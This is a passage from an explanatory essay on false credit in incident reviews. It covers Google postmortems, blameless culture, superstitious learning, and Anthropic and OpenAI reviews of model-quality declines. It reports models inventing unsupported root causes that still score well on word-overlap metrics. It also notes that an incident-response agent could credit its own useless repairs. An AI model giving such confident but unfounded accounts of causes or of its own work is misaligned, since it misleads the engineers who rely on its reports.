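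Nakayashiki also tried changing the instructions for writing lessons, which were originally separate for successes and failures. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the rate of bad switches from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both outcomes, and allowing the model to conclude that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15% and 18%.

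Current models also did well in a test of hindsight bias. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models how likely various outcomes were in 90 everyday situations. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash were then told an outcome and instructed to set it aside. On average, they rated that outcome as slightly less likely than before, which is the opposite of hindsight bias. Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher.

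Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues in which other language models judged legal responsibility and showed far larger hindsight effects than people. A company therefore can't assume that a model that passes one test for hindsight bias will judge the company's incidents fairly.

Models can also name a cause that the evidence doesn't support. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests whether they can identify the cause of a cloud failure from an incident report. Their answers often included plausible but invented causes, left out important technical details or repeated the symptoms in vague terms. In one case, a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers prevented users from uploading files. The model's answer correctly described the upload failure but attributed it to a general problem with a "backend service, API, or database".

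That wrong answer still scored high on two common automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with the correct one. Incident descriptions often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. A model can earn much of the score by describing A accurately, even if it gets B wrong. A company that used these scores to choose a model for investigating incidents could end up with one that writes convincing reviews but gets the causes wrong.

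## How post-incident reviews turn a guess into a rule

An engineer who wrongly believes a restart ended an outage may forget the incident or leave the company. The belief lasts much longer if the company puts it in a post-incident review and then in the instructions for on-call staff. Most people who follow those instructions will never see the evidence behind them.

### How "after" becomes "by"

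According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's book on running online services, senior engineers check the draft of a review, and the team then shares it widely and stores it with others. For the invented chatbot that recovered an hour after a restart, the process might go like this:

| Stage | What the company writes | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | "Restarted a server at 14:00. Answers normal by 15:00." | Both statements are true |
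| Cause | "The server ran short of memory." | The logs contain a memory warning, among other clues |
| Repair | "Resolved by restarting the server." | The recovery came after the restart |
| Action items | "Add a restart to the on-call instructions." | Nothing new |
| Approval | "Checked by senior engineers." | The review is clear and complete |
| Reuse | "If answers go bad, restart the server." | The next team doesn't know where the rule came from |

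False credit enters a post-incident review when staff describe the repair and write that an action fixed the system, although they know only that the system recovered afterwards. Even careful staff can do this, because people who must fill in a box headed "Resolution" will naturally name something they did.

The later stages of a review make people more confident in the lesson without giving them new evidence for it. Google suggests that engineers checking a draft ask whether the team collected the key data, assessed the impact fully, found a deep enough root cause, chose a suitable action plan and told the right people. None of these questions covers whether the repair ended the incident. A later Google chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, describes a checklist that includes getting technical leads to approve the action items. They would have little reason to reject an easy and harmless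 restart.

Google also gives small gifts to the engineers who close the most action items during its twice-yearly "FixIt" weeks. This helps because teams often forget action items that nobody tracks, but closing an item proves only that someone did the work.

Other teams then learn from the review. Google has stored thousands of reviews since 2009, and new engineers act out old incidents in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. The later chapter compares reviews to letters to future colleagues and warns that a poor one can "accidentally teach future teammates a bad lesson".

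A collection of reviews can also mislead engineers about how incidents end. Google's suggested reasons for writing a review include an engineer's intervention and a long recovery time, so a brief failure that ended by itself may not get one. Engineers who search the collection for similar incidents will then find mostly those in which someone intervened, with few that ended without intervention for comparison.

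### Credit in Google's model review

Google's *Example Postmortem* shows how hard it is to assign credit even in a detailed review. It describes an invented outage at a service that searches Shakespeare's works. The discovery of a new sonnet increases traffic 88-fold, and users search for a word that appears in none of the works on file. A bug makes each failed search use up a limited server resource. The servers crash, and the service is down for 66 minutes.

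The staff respond in two ways. One engineer adds the sonnet to the search index, so that searches for the word succeed and no longer trigger the bug. Others send all the traffic to one group of servers, which they are willing to sacrifice, while they add servers elsewhere. Under "Resolution", the review credits the sacrificed group and a tenfold increase in capacity with mitigating the outage, and the new index with stopping the bug's effects. The timeline is less favourable to the extra capacity:

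| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:28 | Staff start doubling the number of servers |
| 15:33 | Servers outside the sacrificed group fail again as traffic returns to them |
| 15:36 | The new index reaches every group, and staff record the outage as mitigated |
| 15:39 | Staff start the increase to ten times the original capacity |
| 15:41–16:00 | Staff gradually restore traffic to all groups, and the outage ends |

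The tenfold increase in capacity began three minutes after the outage was recorded as mitigated, so it can't have caused that improvement. It may have helped afterwards, since the service still had to handle far more traffic than usual. But the new index was already in place, and the timeline doesn't show whether the servers could have handled that traffic without the extra capacity. The evidence that the index helped is stronger, because an engineer had confirmed in the code that searching for a missing word triggered the bug.

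In the review's "Where we got lucky" section, the staff do credit the new index with fixing the fatal search problem. Someone who read only the summary would miss this.

The first action item is to add instructions for this type of failure to the on-call playbook, and staff have already done so. The example doesn't include the new text. Adding capacity is often a sensible response to an overload, but this incident would be weak evidence for making it a rule.

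### What blameless reviews correct

Many software companies try to write blameless reviews, in which they ask why people's actions made sense at the time instead of looking for a culprit. Google traces the practice to healthcare and aviation. John Allspaw popularised it in software at Etsy, an online marketplace. He begins his 2013 account on his blog, Kitchen Soap, by arguing that failure is inevitable in complex systems.

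Punishment makes failures harder to understand. *Article by John Allspaw on Blameless Postmortems in Etsy with key takeaway*, a set of reading notes, describes a cycle in which a company punishes an engineer for an error and other engineers become afraid to describe what they do. Managers then know less about the daily work, hidden faults remain, and errors become more likely. According to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, Etsy tried to break this cycle by letting engineers explain their actions, expectations and assumptions without fear of punishment. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes meetings at which staff build a timeline together and agree on recommendations.

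Allspaw drew on research into accidents outside software. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that an investigation should start with the error, because people usually do what seems reasonable given their goals and what they know. Richard Cook, a physician, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain several faults and that a serious failure needs a combination of them, so it is a mistake to look for one root cause.

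Cook also describes everything operators do as a gamble, since they can't be sure of the result. People recognise this after an accident but tend to forget that successful actions were gambles too. The same applies to repairs, so an engineer who restarts a server is guessing even if the chatbot then recovers.

In a blameless review, reviewers assume that people did the right thing with the information they had. That is fair to the engineer who restarted the server, but it doesn't show whether the restart fixed the problem.

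The usual criticisms of blameless reviews concern how to treat people whose actions contributed to a failure. A company could settle that question fully and still credit the wrong repair. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* argues that teams must still discuss people's mistakes and the reasons for them. J. Paul Reed, a consultant on software operations, has argued that people can't help blaming each other, and that teams should admit this and manage it. Etsy itself wanted to balance safety with accountability, according to the definition of a "just culture" in *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism*.

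Blameless reviews probably reduce false credit indirectly, by making engineers more willing to report everything they tried. Suppose an engineer tries four remedies and the system recovers after the last. If the engineer is afraid of looking incompetent, the review may leave out the first three, and the fourth will look like a quick and accurate diagnosis. With a full list, reviewers can at least see that the fourth was one of several guesses.

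### Two kinds of counterfactual

Dekker warns investigators against sentences such as "they should have checked the logs" or "they could have rolled back sooner". These describe things that did not happen, and often depend on knowledge the people involved did not have. They can also end an investigation too early, because reviewers who have decided what an engineer failed to do may see no need to explain what the engineer did.

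But anyone who credits the restart is also using a counterfactual, namely that the chatbot would still have been failing at three o'clock without it. This is a different claim from one about what the engineer should have done:

| | About the engineer | About the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Example** | "The engineer should have waited before restarting." | "The chatbot would have recovered by three without the restart." |
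| **Purpose** | To judge a decision | To estimate the effect of an action |
| **Knowledge that counts** | What the engineer knew at two o'clock | Everything anyone has learned since |
| **Useful evidence** | The engineer's account, messages and screens | Logs, experiments and similar failures that nobody treated |

Hindsight is unfair in the first column, because the engineer couldn't have used it, but necessary in the second. If the team discovers a week later that the fault always clears after an hour, it needs to take this into account when deciding what the restart did.

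A claim about the system can also mention people. One example is "If they had rolled back at noon, the outage would have ended at noon", which may well be true. Dekker's objection applies when a reviewer goes on to conclude that the people involved should have known to roll back.

Reviewers already rely on counterfactuals about systems when they propose preventive measures. A team that adds an alarm must believe that the incident would have been shorter or less likely with one.

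They also use counterfactuals to praise people. In the earlier chapter, Google describes an engineer whose new release brought down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer immediately rolled it back, which Google writes prevented a much longer outage. The engineer received two bonuses and applause from thousands of colleagues at a company meeting in 2014. Google is probably right, because the rollback removed the change that had caused the problem. But a team that bans "you should have acted sooner" while welcoming "you saved us" will question harmful actions more carefully than apparently helpful ones. Suggesting that a repair had been unnecessary would also take some courage after public applause.

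It is hard to tell whether the warning against counterfactuals has discouraged people from asking what would have happened without a repair, because the evidence is only indirect. Google's questions for reviewers don't include this one, but there are simpler explanations, such as the focus on preventing the next incident and the lack of data on untreated ones. A team that has learned to avoid "what if" might also drop the question because it sounds like criticism. Blamelessness doesn't ensure that reviewers ask the question, but on balance it probably makes it easier to ask, because an engineer who fears punishment has a strong motive to insist that the repair worked.

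### How the method shapes the findings

The method of an investigation affects which causes it finds. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals, each of which relied on assumptions about how accidents happen. The paper argues that investigators tend to find the types of cause those assumptions include. The organisation then tries to fix the causes they find.

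*What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), by the same researchers, uses interviews with 22 accident investigators in Sweden to study how investigators choose remedies. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which the organisation already had a remedy, so the available remedies can determine how far an investigation goes.

Both effects could easily lead reviewers to credit the wrong cause. Reviewers usually look for something that broke and something that staff repaired. If the chatbot recovered because users went home for the evening, neither explains the recovery, but reviewers can always credit a restart. In its model review, Google recommends asking "why" repeatedly (the 5 Whys) to find out how an incident came about. In its later chapter, Google tells reviewers to explain how staff mitigated the incident, but offers no similar technique for finding out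 why it ended.

That chapter also calls a review without action items ineffective. This is good advice for avoiding reviews that change nothing, but it could push a team with no clear explanation to adopt a doubtful remedy. The team could instead make investigating the recovery an action item, as Böschen's colleagues did when they searched the source code to find out why their machines had come back after an hour.

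Google has begun to look beyond failed components when it studies outages. In the safety engineering chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) ask what a company can learn from a major outage in which no single component failed. They describe a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them.

### Average recovery times

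Checking whether incidents become shorter would be a poor way for a company to test its new rules. Many companies track the mean time to recovery, and Google's software for analysing reviews can chart the mean duration of incidents.

The Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, collects incident reports published by software companies. Its researchers found that most incidents are fairly short but a few are extremely long, and those few can determine the mean. They also found little relationship between an incident's length and its severity, and advised companies to stop measuring reliability by mean recovery time. Štěpán Davidovič, a Google engineer, reached a similar conclusion in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021) by simulating improvements in real incident data.

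Suppose a company has 40 incidents every quarter, and the standard deviation of their durations is twice the mean because a few last for days. Even if nothing changes, the mean duration will fall by more than 10% from one quarter to the next roughly 40% of the time. If the company introduces a useless restart rule between two quarters, the rule therefore has a good chance of appearing to work.

Companies with many incidents can test a tool by comparing incidents handled with and without it. *AI in SRE*, an undated paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that Google ran such an A/B test on an AI tool that suggests possible causes to on-call engineers. The tool reduced the mean time to mitigate an incident by 10%. This is much better evidence than a fall in mitigation time from one quarter to the next, but it supports the tool as a whole and can't show which of the repairs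 that engineers chose with its help were necessary.

### Superstitious learning

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. Some began to repeat what they had been doing just before the food arrived, such as walking in circles. When a system recovers by itself, the recovery similarly reinforces whatever engineers did just before it.

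Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, apply the idea to organisations. They call learning superstitious when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how their actions affect the results. This often happens when the results hardly depend on the actions. An organisation that does well whatever it tries becomes committed to the routines it happened to try early on, while one that does badly whatever it tries keeps changing its routines in search of one that works.

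Both patterns could occur in incident response. If a fault almost always clears within an hour, the first remedy staff try will probably become the standard one. If a fault needs a repair that nobody has found, staff may keep replacing one useless instruction with another.

Once a routine exists, it is hard to learn that it is useless. Levitt and March point out that routines preserve the lessons of an organisation's history but not the history itself, so newcomers can't easily check those lessons. Supporters of a policy also tend to blame its failures on people not pursuing it vigorously enough. A team that believes in restarts might respond to a failed one by restarting more servers next time.

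Practice can make the problem worse. Levitt and March describe a "competency trap", in which an organisation becomes skilled at an inferior procedure by using it often, and so never gains enough experience with a better one. Engineers who restart servers every week will become quick at it but may get little practice at diagnosing faults. Restarting will then look like the better method, partly because they have practised it more.

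Serious incidents are also rare, so organisations have little to learn from. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes a conflict between getting people to agree on what happened and interpreting it correctly. A review meeting is a good way to reach agreement. If everyone accepts that the restart fixed the system, staff can write clear instructions and respond together next time, even if the restart made no difference.

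A general lesson from one event can still be sensible. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* draws three lessons from a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016, including that staff should take bigger risks to end an outage only when it is more severe. The reasoning behind that rule is sound and would be just as convincing if the outage had never happened. The claim that a particular restart fixes a particular fault has no similar reasoning to support it independently of the incident.

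Organisations can learn from each other's experience, but Levitt and March warn that those experiences may not be independent. Some of what an organisation hears from others may have started with what it told them. They cite a Hans Christian Andersen story in which a hen loses one feather and the gossip comes back to the henhouse as a tale of five dead hens. Suppose ten teams adopt the restart rule from one review, and each then sees some recoveries after restarts. The company may think it has ten separate confirmations, even though all ten teams started with the same guess.

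Levitt and March recommend making fewer changes, avoiding several changes at once, and waiting long enough to understand the results. Engineers can rarely follow this advice during an outage, when they need to restore service quickly, but they can follow it when they decide what to put in the permanent instructions.

### Confident banks and written manuals

Zollo (2009), in *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, looked for superstitious learning in mergers between US banks. When managers rated their earlier acquisitions as more successful, the next one tended to turn out worse. This pattern was stronger in banks that had made more acquisitions.

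*Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005), an earlier version of the study, covers 167 acquisitions by 29 banks between 1986 and 1995. Managers rated their past acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo measured the results of each new acquisition by comparing the bank's share performance over the next three years with that of companies of similar size and valuation. The ratings had almost no correlation with this measure (0.06), which suggests that managers could not easily tell which acquisitions had succeeded.

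Zollo's explanation is that experience increases both competence and confidence, but confidence can grow faster. He also considered regression to the mean, but by itself that would bring banks with good records back towards the average, not below it. It should also matter less for banks with long records, where Zollo found a stronger effect.

The study has other weaknesses. Managers rated all their acquisitions in a single survey in 1996, so their answers may not reflect what they believed before each acquisition. A bank's share price also depends on much more than its latest merger. And although software incidents and bank mergers both have unclear causes, engineers can usually tell when a service is working again, even if they struggle to know why.

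One of Zollo's findings partly supports formal reviews. He counted the written tools each bank had developed for handling acquisitions, such as checklists, manuals for combining computer systems, and models for planning staff numbers. A good opinion of past acquisitions did less harm in banks with more of these tools, and he estimated that it did none in banks one standard deviation above the average. Zollo suggests that writing a manual forces managers to spell out how each action leads to a result, which exposes hidden assumptions.

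The defence is only partial because Zollo counted manuals, checklists and models, but not reviews of past mergers. Banks that write manuals may also be better managed in other ways. Still, his result is a good reason not to blame false lessons on writing itself. Engineers who have to explain how a restart could have cured the chatbot may notice that they don't know. If they write only "restart the server", they learn nothing from writing it, and their guess looks more reliable than it is.

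### When AI agents learn from the records

Google now also uses records of past repairs to evaluate and improve AI agents that respond to incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe one called AI Operator, which investigates alerts and proposes repairs. It carries out repairs for minor incidents itself, but needs human approval for critical operations.

When an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, Google's software lists the repairs that staff seem to have applied. The engineer accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion, and the answers become "Golden" data for judging agents that propose repairs. An agent's repair counts as correct only if it exactly matches the recorded one, including details such as the software version.

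This checks whether the agent would have done what the staff did. If the staff restarted a service needlessly and an engineer confirms the restart because it happened, an agent that proposed the same restart would score well. One that recommended waiting would presumably score badly, even if waiting would have worked just as well. Engineers can reject a suggestion, but it is hard to judge what fixed a service just after it has recovered.

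AI Operator can also collect misleading evidence of its own. After it applies a repair, it waits for a set time and stops if the alert has cleared. Otherwise it investigates again and looks for another repair. If it tries useless repairs until a fault ends by itself, the last one will appear to have worked. Google hopes agents will eventually handle routine incidents without human help, including "known transient task failures", which are especially likely to end on their own.

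Google keeps a complete record of what AI Operator did in thousands of incidents, far more than most teams of engineers have experienced. But to tell which repairs were needless, Google also needs to know how similar incidents ended when neither people nor agents intervened.

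## What AI labs' published reviews credit for recovery

AI companies occasionally publish reviews of their own failures, usually after many users have complained. The most detailed come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Useful questions about each review are what failed, what staff changed, what evidence connects the change to the recovery, and what nobody could explain.

Most of these reviews concern models whose answers got worse, not services that stopped working. Staff may struggle to tell whether a model that was giving a few more bad answers than usual has recovered, whereas an outage has a clear end. A claim that a fix worked therefore depends heavily on how well staff understand the fault.

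### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that serve its models:

| Bug | What went wrong | Models and dates | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | Sonnet 4 from 5 August: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Corrected routing from 4 September |
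| Wrong setting | Tokens that should be rare got high probabilities, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August, Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler | A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave wrong results | Haiku 3.5 from late August, probably also Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks from 4 September, then a different method |

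(A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip.)

The evidence is strongest for the routing fix. Anthropic could count the requests that had gone to the wrong servers, and it knew that their number had grown because a routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent more short requests to servers meant for long ones. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. The system tended to send a user's next messages to the same server, so some people got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Because the misrouting came from a known rule, correcting that rule convincingly explains why it stopped.

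Rolling back the wrong setting explains only part of the recovery. By Anthropic's dates, the corrupted answers from Opus 4 and 4.1 ended on 28 August, five days before the rollback. Anthropic does not explain why. Another software update may have replaced the setting on those servers, or the requests may have moved to other chips. For Sonnet 4, the corruption ended on the day of the rollback. The corruption was also hard to mistake for ordinary variation, since it put Thai characters in the middle of English answers.

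Anthropic took weeks to find the bugs, partly because the first complaints looked like the usual fluctuation in user feedback. Its tests also missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It could make an error because of a faulty server, correct it a few steps later, and still pass. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

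Two of the repairs came within two days of each other, so a fall in complaints could not have shown which one helped. Anthropic instead credits the repairs based on its knowledge of how each bug worked.

Anthropic was less cautious while the incident was still going on. In *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, it announced on 9 September that it had found and resolved two issues. Three days later it added that the second issue also affected Opus 3, and it rolled back the faulty code for that model the same day. Anthropic had called the second issue resolved after fixing only the models in which it had found the fault.

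In the first notice, Anthropic also listed Sonnet 4 among the models this second bug had affected. It was less sure in the full review, which said its engineers had investigated extensively and could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4. They rolled back the code there anyway as a precaution. This was sensible, but any later improvement in Sonnet 4's answers is no evidence that the compiler bug had affected them, because Sonnet 4 also had the other two bugs and Anthropic fixed those at about the same time.

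### The workaround that hid a second bug

Anthropic's December 2024 workaround led to the clearest false lesson in any of these reviews. Engineers added it because the most probable token occasionally went missing at temperature zero.

By August 2025, they had found a cause. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler sometimes converted part of the calculation to 32 bits to make it faster, so different steps could give different tokens the highest probability. In a simplified example, one step might record the most probable token's probability as 0.4010 while another rounds it to 0.4004. If the software keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4010, it will discard the most probable one.

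The engineers had good evidence for this explanation. On 11 August, according to Anthropic, they added a short program to their code that reproduced the disagreement on demand. On 26 August, they deployed a rewrite that corrected the disagreement, and they removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

But the software had a second bug. It ranked tokens with a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they would hardly matter. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the method lost the most probable token instead. The workaround had been hiding this bug too, so removing the workaround made some of Claude's answers worse.

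The engineers' explanation was therefore correct but incomplete. A program that reproduces a failure proves that one cause is enough to produce it, but there may be others. Correcting the precision problem did not prove that the workaround was no longer needed.

A quick check after the removal might not have revealed the mistake, because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The second bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

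This was a case of masking rather than self-recovery. The December workaround brought back the missing tokens, but engineers were mistaken about why it worked. The evidence for the final repair is much stronger. Engineers reproduced the second bug in a small program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor. They then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which had become fast enough to use, and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Claude no longer depends on the faulty step that the workaround had masked.

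### Many small repairs to Codex

OpenAI had less success finding the cause of complaints about Codex, its coding agent. Complaints increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025, although neither the company's main product measures nor its staff's own experience showed an obvious problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation by the Codex team, which Tibo (Thibault Sottiaux) leads. For a week, a group of engineers did nothing but think of possible causes and test them one by one.

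They found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. They concluded that users were probably seeing a combination of gradual changes in the model's behaviour and several smaller faults:

| Possible cause | What the team found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Slightly worse test results, with some support from data on how many users came back | Removed the hardware |
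| Summarising long conversations to free up context | Accuracy fell as the number of summaries in a session rose | Improved the summaries and added a warning |
| A bug in how the software restricts the choice of tokens | It explained answers that changed language mid-sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions | Prepared a fix |
| Two extra line breaks in the model's input | No effect on performance | Ruled it out |
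| Two months of changes to the instructions | No decline in tests | Ruled them out |

The last two rows are a strength of the review. Extra line breaks are easy to remove, and a less careful team might have removed them, seen complaints fall, and announced that the line breaks were the cause.

The team made many other changes in the same period. It removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and was removing another 80. It also moved all OpenAI staff to the version of Codex that customers use. These are sensible ways to narrow the search for a cause, but they would make a recovery very hard to explain. If complaints fell in November, any of these changes could be responsible. Complaints might also have fallen anyway, because OpenAI began its investigation when complaints were unusually high.

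Tibo avoids this mistake by not claiming that Codex has recovered. In the review, Tibo reports a series of improvements, says more are coming, and announces a permanent team to monitor how well Codex works in practice.

OpenAI also openly withdrew a fix it had made in version 0.54.0 of Codex. It had set Codex to use a particular version of musl, a library of basic functions, to solve a problem with looking up internet addresses. OpenAI later added a warning to the release notes that this had "turned out to be the wrong fix". Codex had been failing to start on some Linux computers, and OpenAI reported that reversing the change in version 0.55.0 fixed this. Reversing a single change is good evidence about its effects, and OpenAI listed only one other code change in that version.

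### The fault that the Codex review missed

One serious fault was already present when OpenAI published its Codex review and remained for more than two months afterwards. Fitch explains in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* how a user found it.

Codex runs other programs, such as tests or data analysis, to do its work. From version 0.43.0, released on 1 October 2025, a security measure removed settings that tell those programs where to find shared code libraries. Programs that couldn't find a fast mathematics library used a slow one instead of crashing, and those that couldn't find the software for a graphics chip used the ordinary processor. The measure ran before Codex's main program started, so it also ran before any logging that might have recorded it.

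Fitch measured one calculation at about 2.71 seconds with the fault, 11.3 times as long as the 0.239 seconds it took without it. Fitch also reports that some work on graphics chips ran 100 to 300 times slower, but gives no detailed measurements. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than ten times and thanked Fitch for the investigation.

Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. OpenAI explained in the accompanying note that it had added the security measure because it "seemed like a prudent thing to do", not because of a known threat. OpenAI removed the measure from the Codex program but kept it in a related one. There is strong evidence that the fix caused the recovery, because the mechanism is known and the same calculation ran much faster once the settings were restored.

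The earlier review came close to finding this fault. It tested every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including versions from before and after the security measure, and found that they performed equally on a number of tests. Presumably those tests did not depend on the missing libraries. Moving OpenAI's staff to the customer version would not necessarily have helped find the fault either, since it affected only computers set up in certain ways.

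The fault might explain something that the review attributed to the model. Some users had complained that tasks took too long, and the team noticed that the model sometimes retried a task with a longer time limit. Tibo puts this down to GPT-5-Codex being designed to be persistent, but tools that ran ten times slower than expected would also need longer limits. Nobody has shown that the tools were this slow in the sessions the team examined.

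It would also be wrong to treat the faulty version as the large cause that OpenAI had failed to find, because complaints had begun to grow around 15 September, about two weeks before its release, and most users probably did not rely on the affected libraries. Fitch writes that OpenAI's specialists investigated for weeks and gave up, but Tibo describes one intensive week followed by a permanent team.

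### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic reviewed another decline, this time in Claude Code, and blamed three changes to the product. It found no fault in the models or the servers that run them. The changes overlapped and affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers, after some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's own tests had shown that the lower setting made the model slightly less capable. When users complained, the company first made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April it restored the higher one. The tests support the claim that restoring it improved answers, but the review has no figures on how much they improved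 for users.

The bug that made Claude Code forgetful, described earlier, came from a change on 26 March that was meant to save computation. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, because an internal experiment and an unrelated display change hid it. They fixed it on 10 April. The code explains the symptoms well, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning on every turn will forget why it did things.

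Anthropic was more tentative about a related complaint, that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly. It said it believed the same bug was responsible. This is plausible, because each time the bug deleted reasoning from a conversation, the servers could no longer reuse their saved work and had to process the text again. But the review includes no measurement of how much of the extra usage came from this reprocessing.

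The last change, on 16 April, was meant to make a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request, to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had found no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

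Removing one line at a time (ablation) is a better way to find a cause than watching complaints, because everything else stays the same, but a drop in the score can still be due to chance. If a test has 500 tasks, the model solves 60% of them, and each result is an independent draw, two runs with identical prompts will differ by three percentage points or more about a third of the time. Engineers who try many lines on many tests will see some drops of this size by chance. Anthropic did not publish the size of the test or the number of comparisons. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and there was little risk in withdrawing an instruction that users did not need.

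Even if the 3% is exactly right, this line can explain only a small part of the complaints. It was in use for four days in April, but Anthropic had started looking into reports in early March.

InfoQ (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from one user's workaround for poor answers, writing that its success "validates the postmortem's diagnosis" of the word limit. But the user blamed several instructions, including one that discouraged Claude from rereading files, as well as the way Anthropic had trained the model. The workaround was meant to address all of these, so its success can't show that the word limit was to blame.

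Stella Laurenzo also analysed Claude Code from outside the company and detected a decline, but Anthropic disputed Laurenzo's explanation. An outsider can tell from records of an agent's behaviour that it has got worse without knowing which of several simultaneous changes was responsible, because outsiders usually can't switch those changes off one by one.

Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April, three days after the last repair. This was a reasonable apology, but it would make any later fall in complaints harder to interpret, because people may be more forgiving of a service when they have just been given more of it.

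### Fixes that "could explain" a decline

OpenAI faced similar complaints in May 2026, when Codex was running on GPT-5.5. On 15 May, Sottiaux wrote that the team was investigating but had nothing conclusive yet, and that its systems were healthy. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, praised the team for taking such reports seriously even when people have just got used to a model and want a better one. If that explained the May complaints, there was no failure to fix.

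The next day, Sottiaux wrote that the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" a decline over roughly the previous 48 hours (quoted in Editor J, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*). About six hours later, Sottiaux added, "Confirmed stable and recovered." OpenAI published no review afterwards and did not disclose what the two issues were, so outsiders can't judge whether either could have caused the decline.

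Sottiaux's first message was careful, but Editor J's account of it was less so. The article quotes the words "could explain" but elsewhere says Sottiaux had acknowledged that two bugs "had degraded" GPT-5.5, which presents a possible cause as an established one.

*A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims* reports an outside test in which GPT-5.5 attempted the same 21 programming tasks on 5 May and 18 May. The model solved 19 the first time and 18 the second. It produced a change equivalent to the human programmer's in 14 cases and then in 12, while its average code quality score rose slightly. These differences are well within what chance would produce.

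The test could have missed a real decline, because with so few tasks the number solved would have had to drop from 19 to about 13 to make chance an unlikely explanation. The second run also came two days after the announced fixes, so its result is consistent with a short decline that OpenAI repaired, one that ended by itself, or no decline at all. To tell these apart, someone would have had to run the tasks during the 48 hours in question.

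Users found it hard to tell from their own work whether a fix had worked. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, someone said that OpenAI had recently released a fix. One user asked when, but got no date. The user who started the thread first wrote "I cannot tell if the issue has been fixed" and later decided it had not been. Another found Codex faster than ever and wrote "Whatever fix they did I am loving it!", but someone objected that the problem had been accuracy, not speed.

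The user who started the thread also asked a rival model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check GPT-5.5's work, and took its criticisms as confirmation that GPT-5.5 had become worse. The criticisms of the code may have been correct, but bad code doesn't show that the model used to write better code. To show that, the user would have needed to compare it with GPT-5.5's answers to similar requests from a few weeks earlier.

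Some faults leave much clearer evidence. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) discusses an OpenAI review from 30 April about models that kept inserting the word "goblin" into code and explanations where it didn't belong. OpenAI traced the habit to failures in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for certain outputs. The failures had affected every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. A fault that persists across several versions is unlikely to disappear overnight, and a count of one odd word is much easier to interpret than an impression that the model has got worse.

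### Wording on status pages

Most incidents never get a full review, and the only public record is a few lines on a status page. Staff write these lines in a hurry to tell customers whether the service is working, and often don't make clear why it recovered.

In one undated notice, OpenAI reported that error rates had risen by 5% to 10% across all its models. After finding the cause, it expected a fix to take a couple of hours to prepare and deploy. In the final update, it wrote that the fix "is being deployed" and that the system "is now operating normally". Perhaps the fix had already reached enough servers to end the errors. The errors might also have ended on their own, or the writer may have been careless about tenses. Someone who later looks for successful fixes would probably count this as one.

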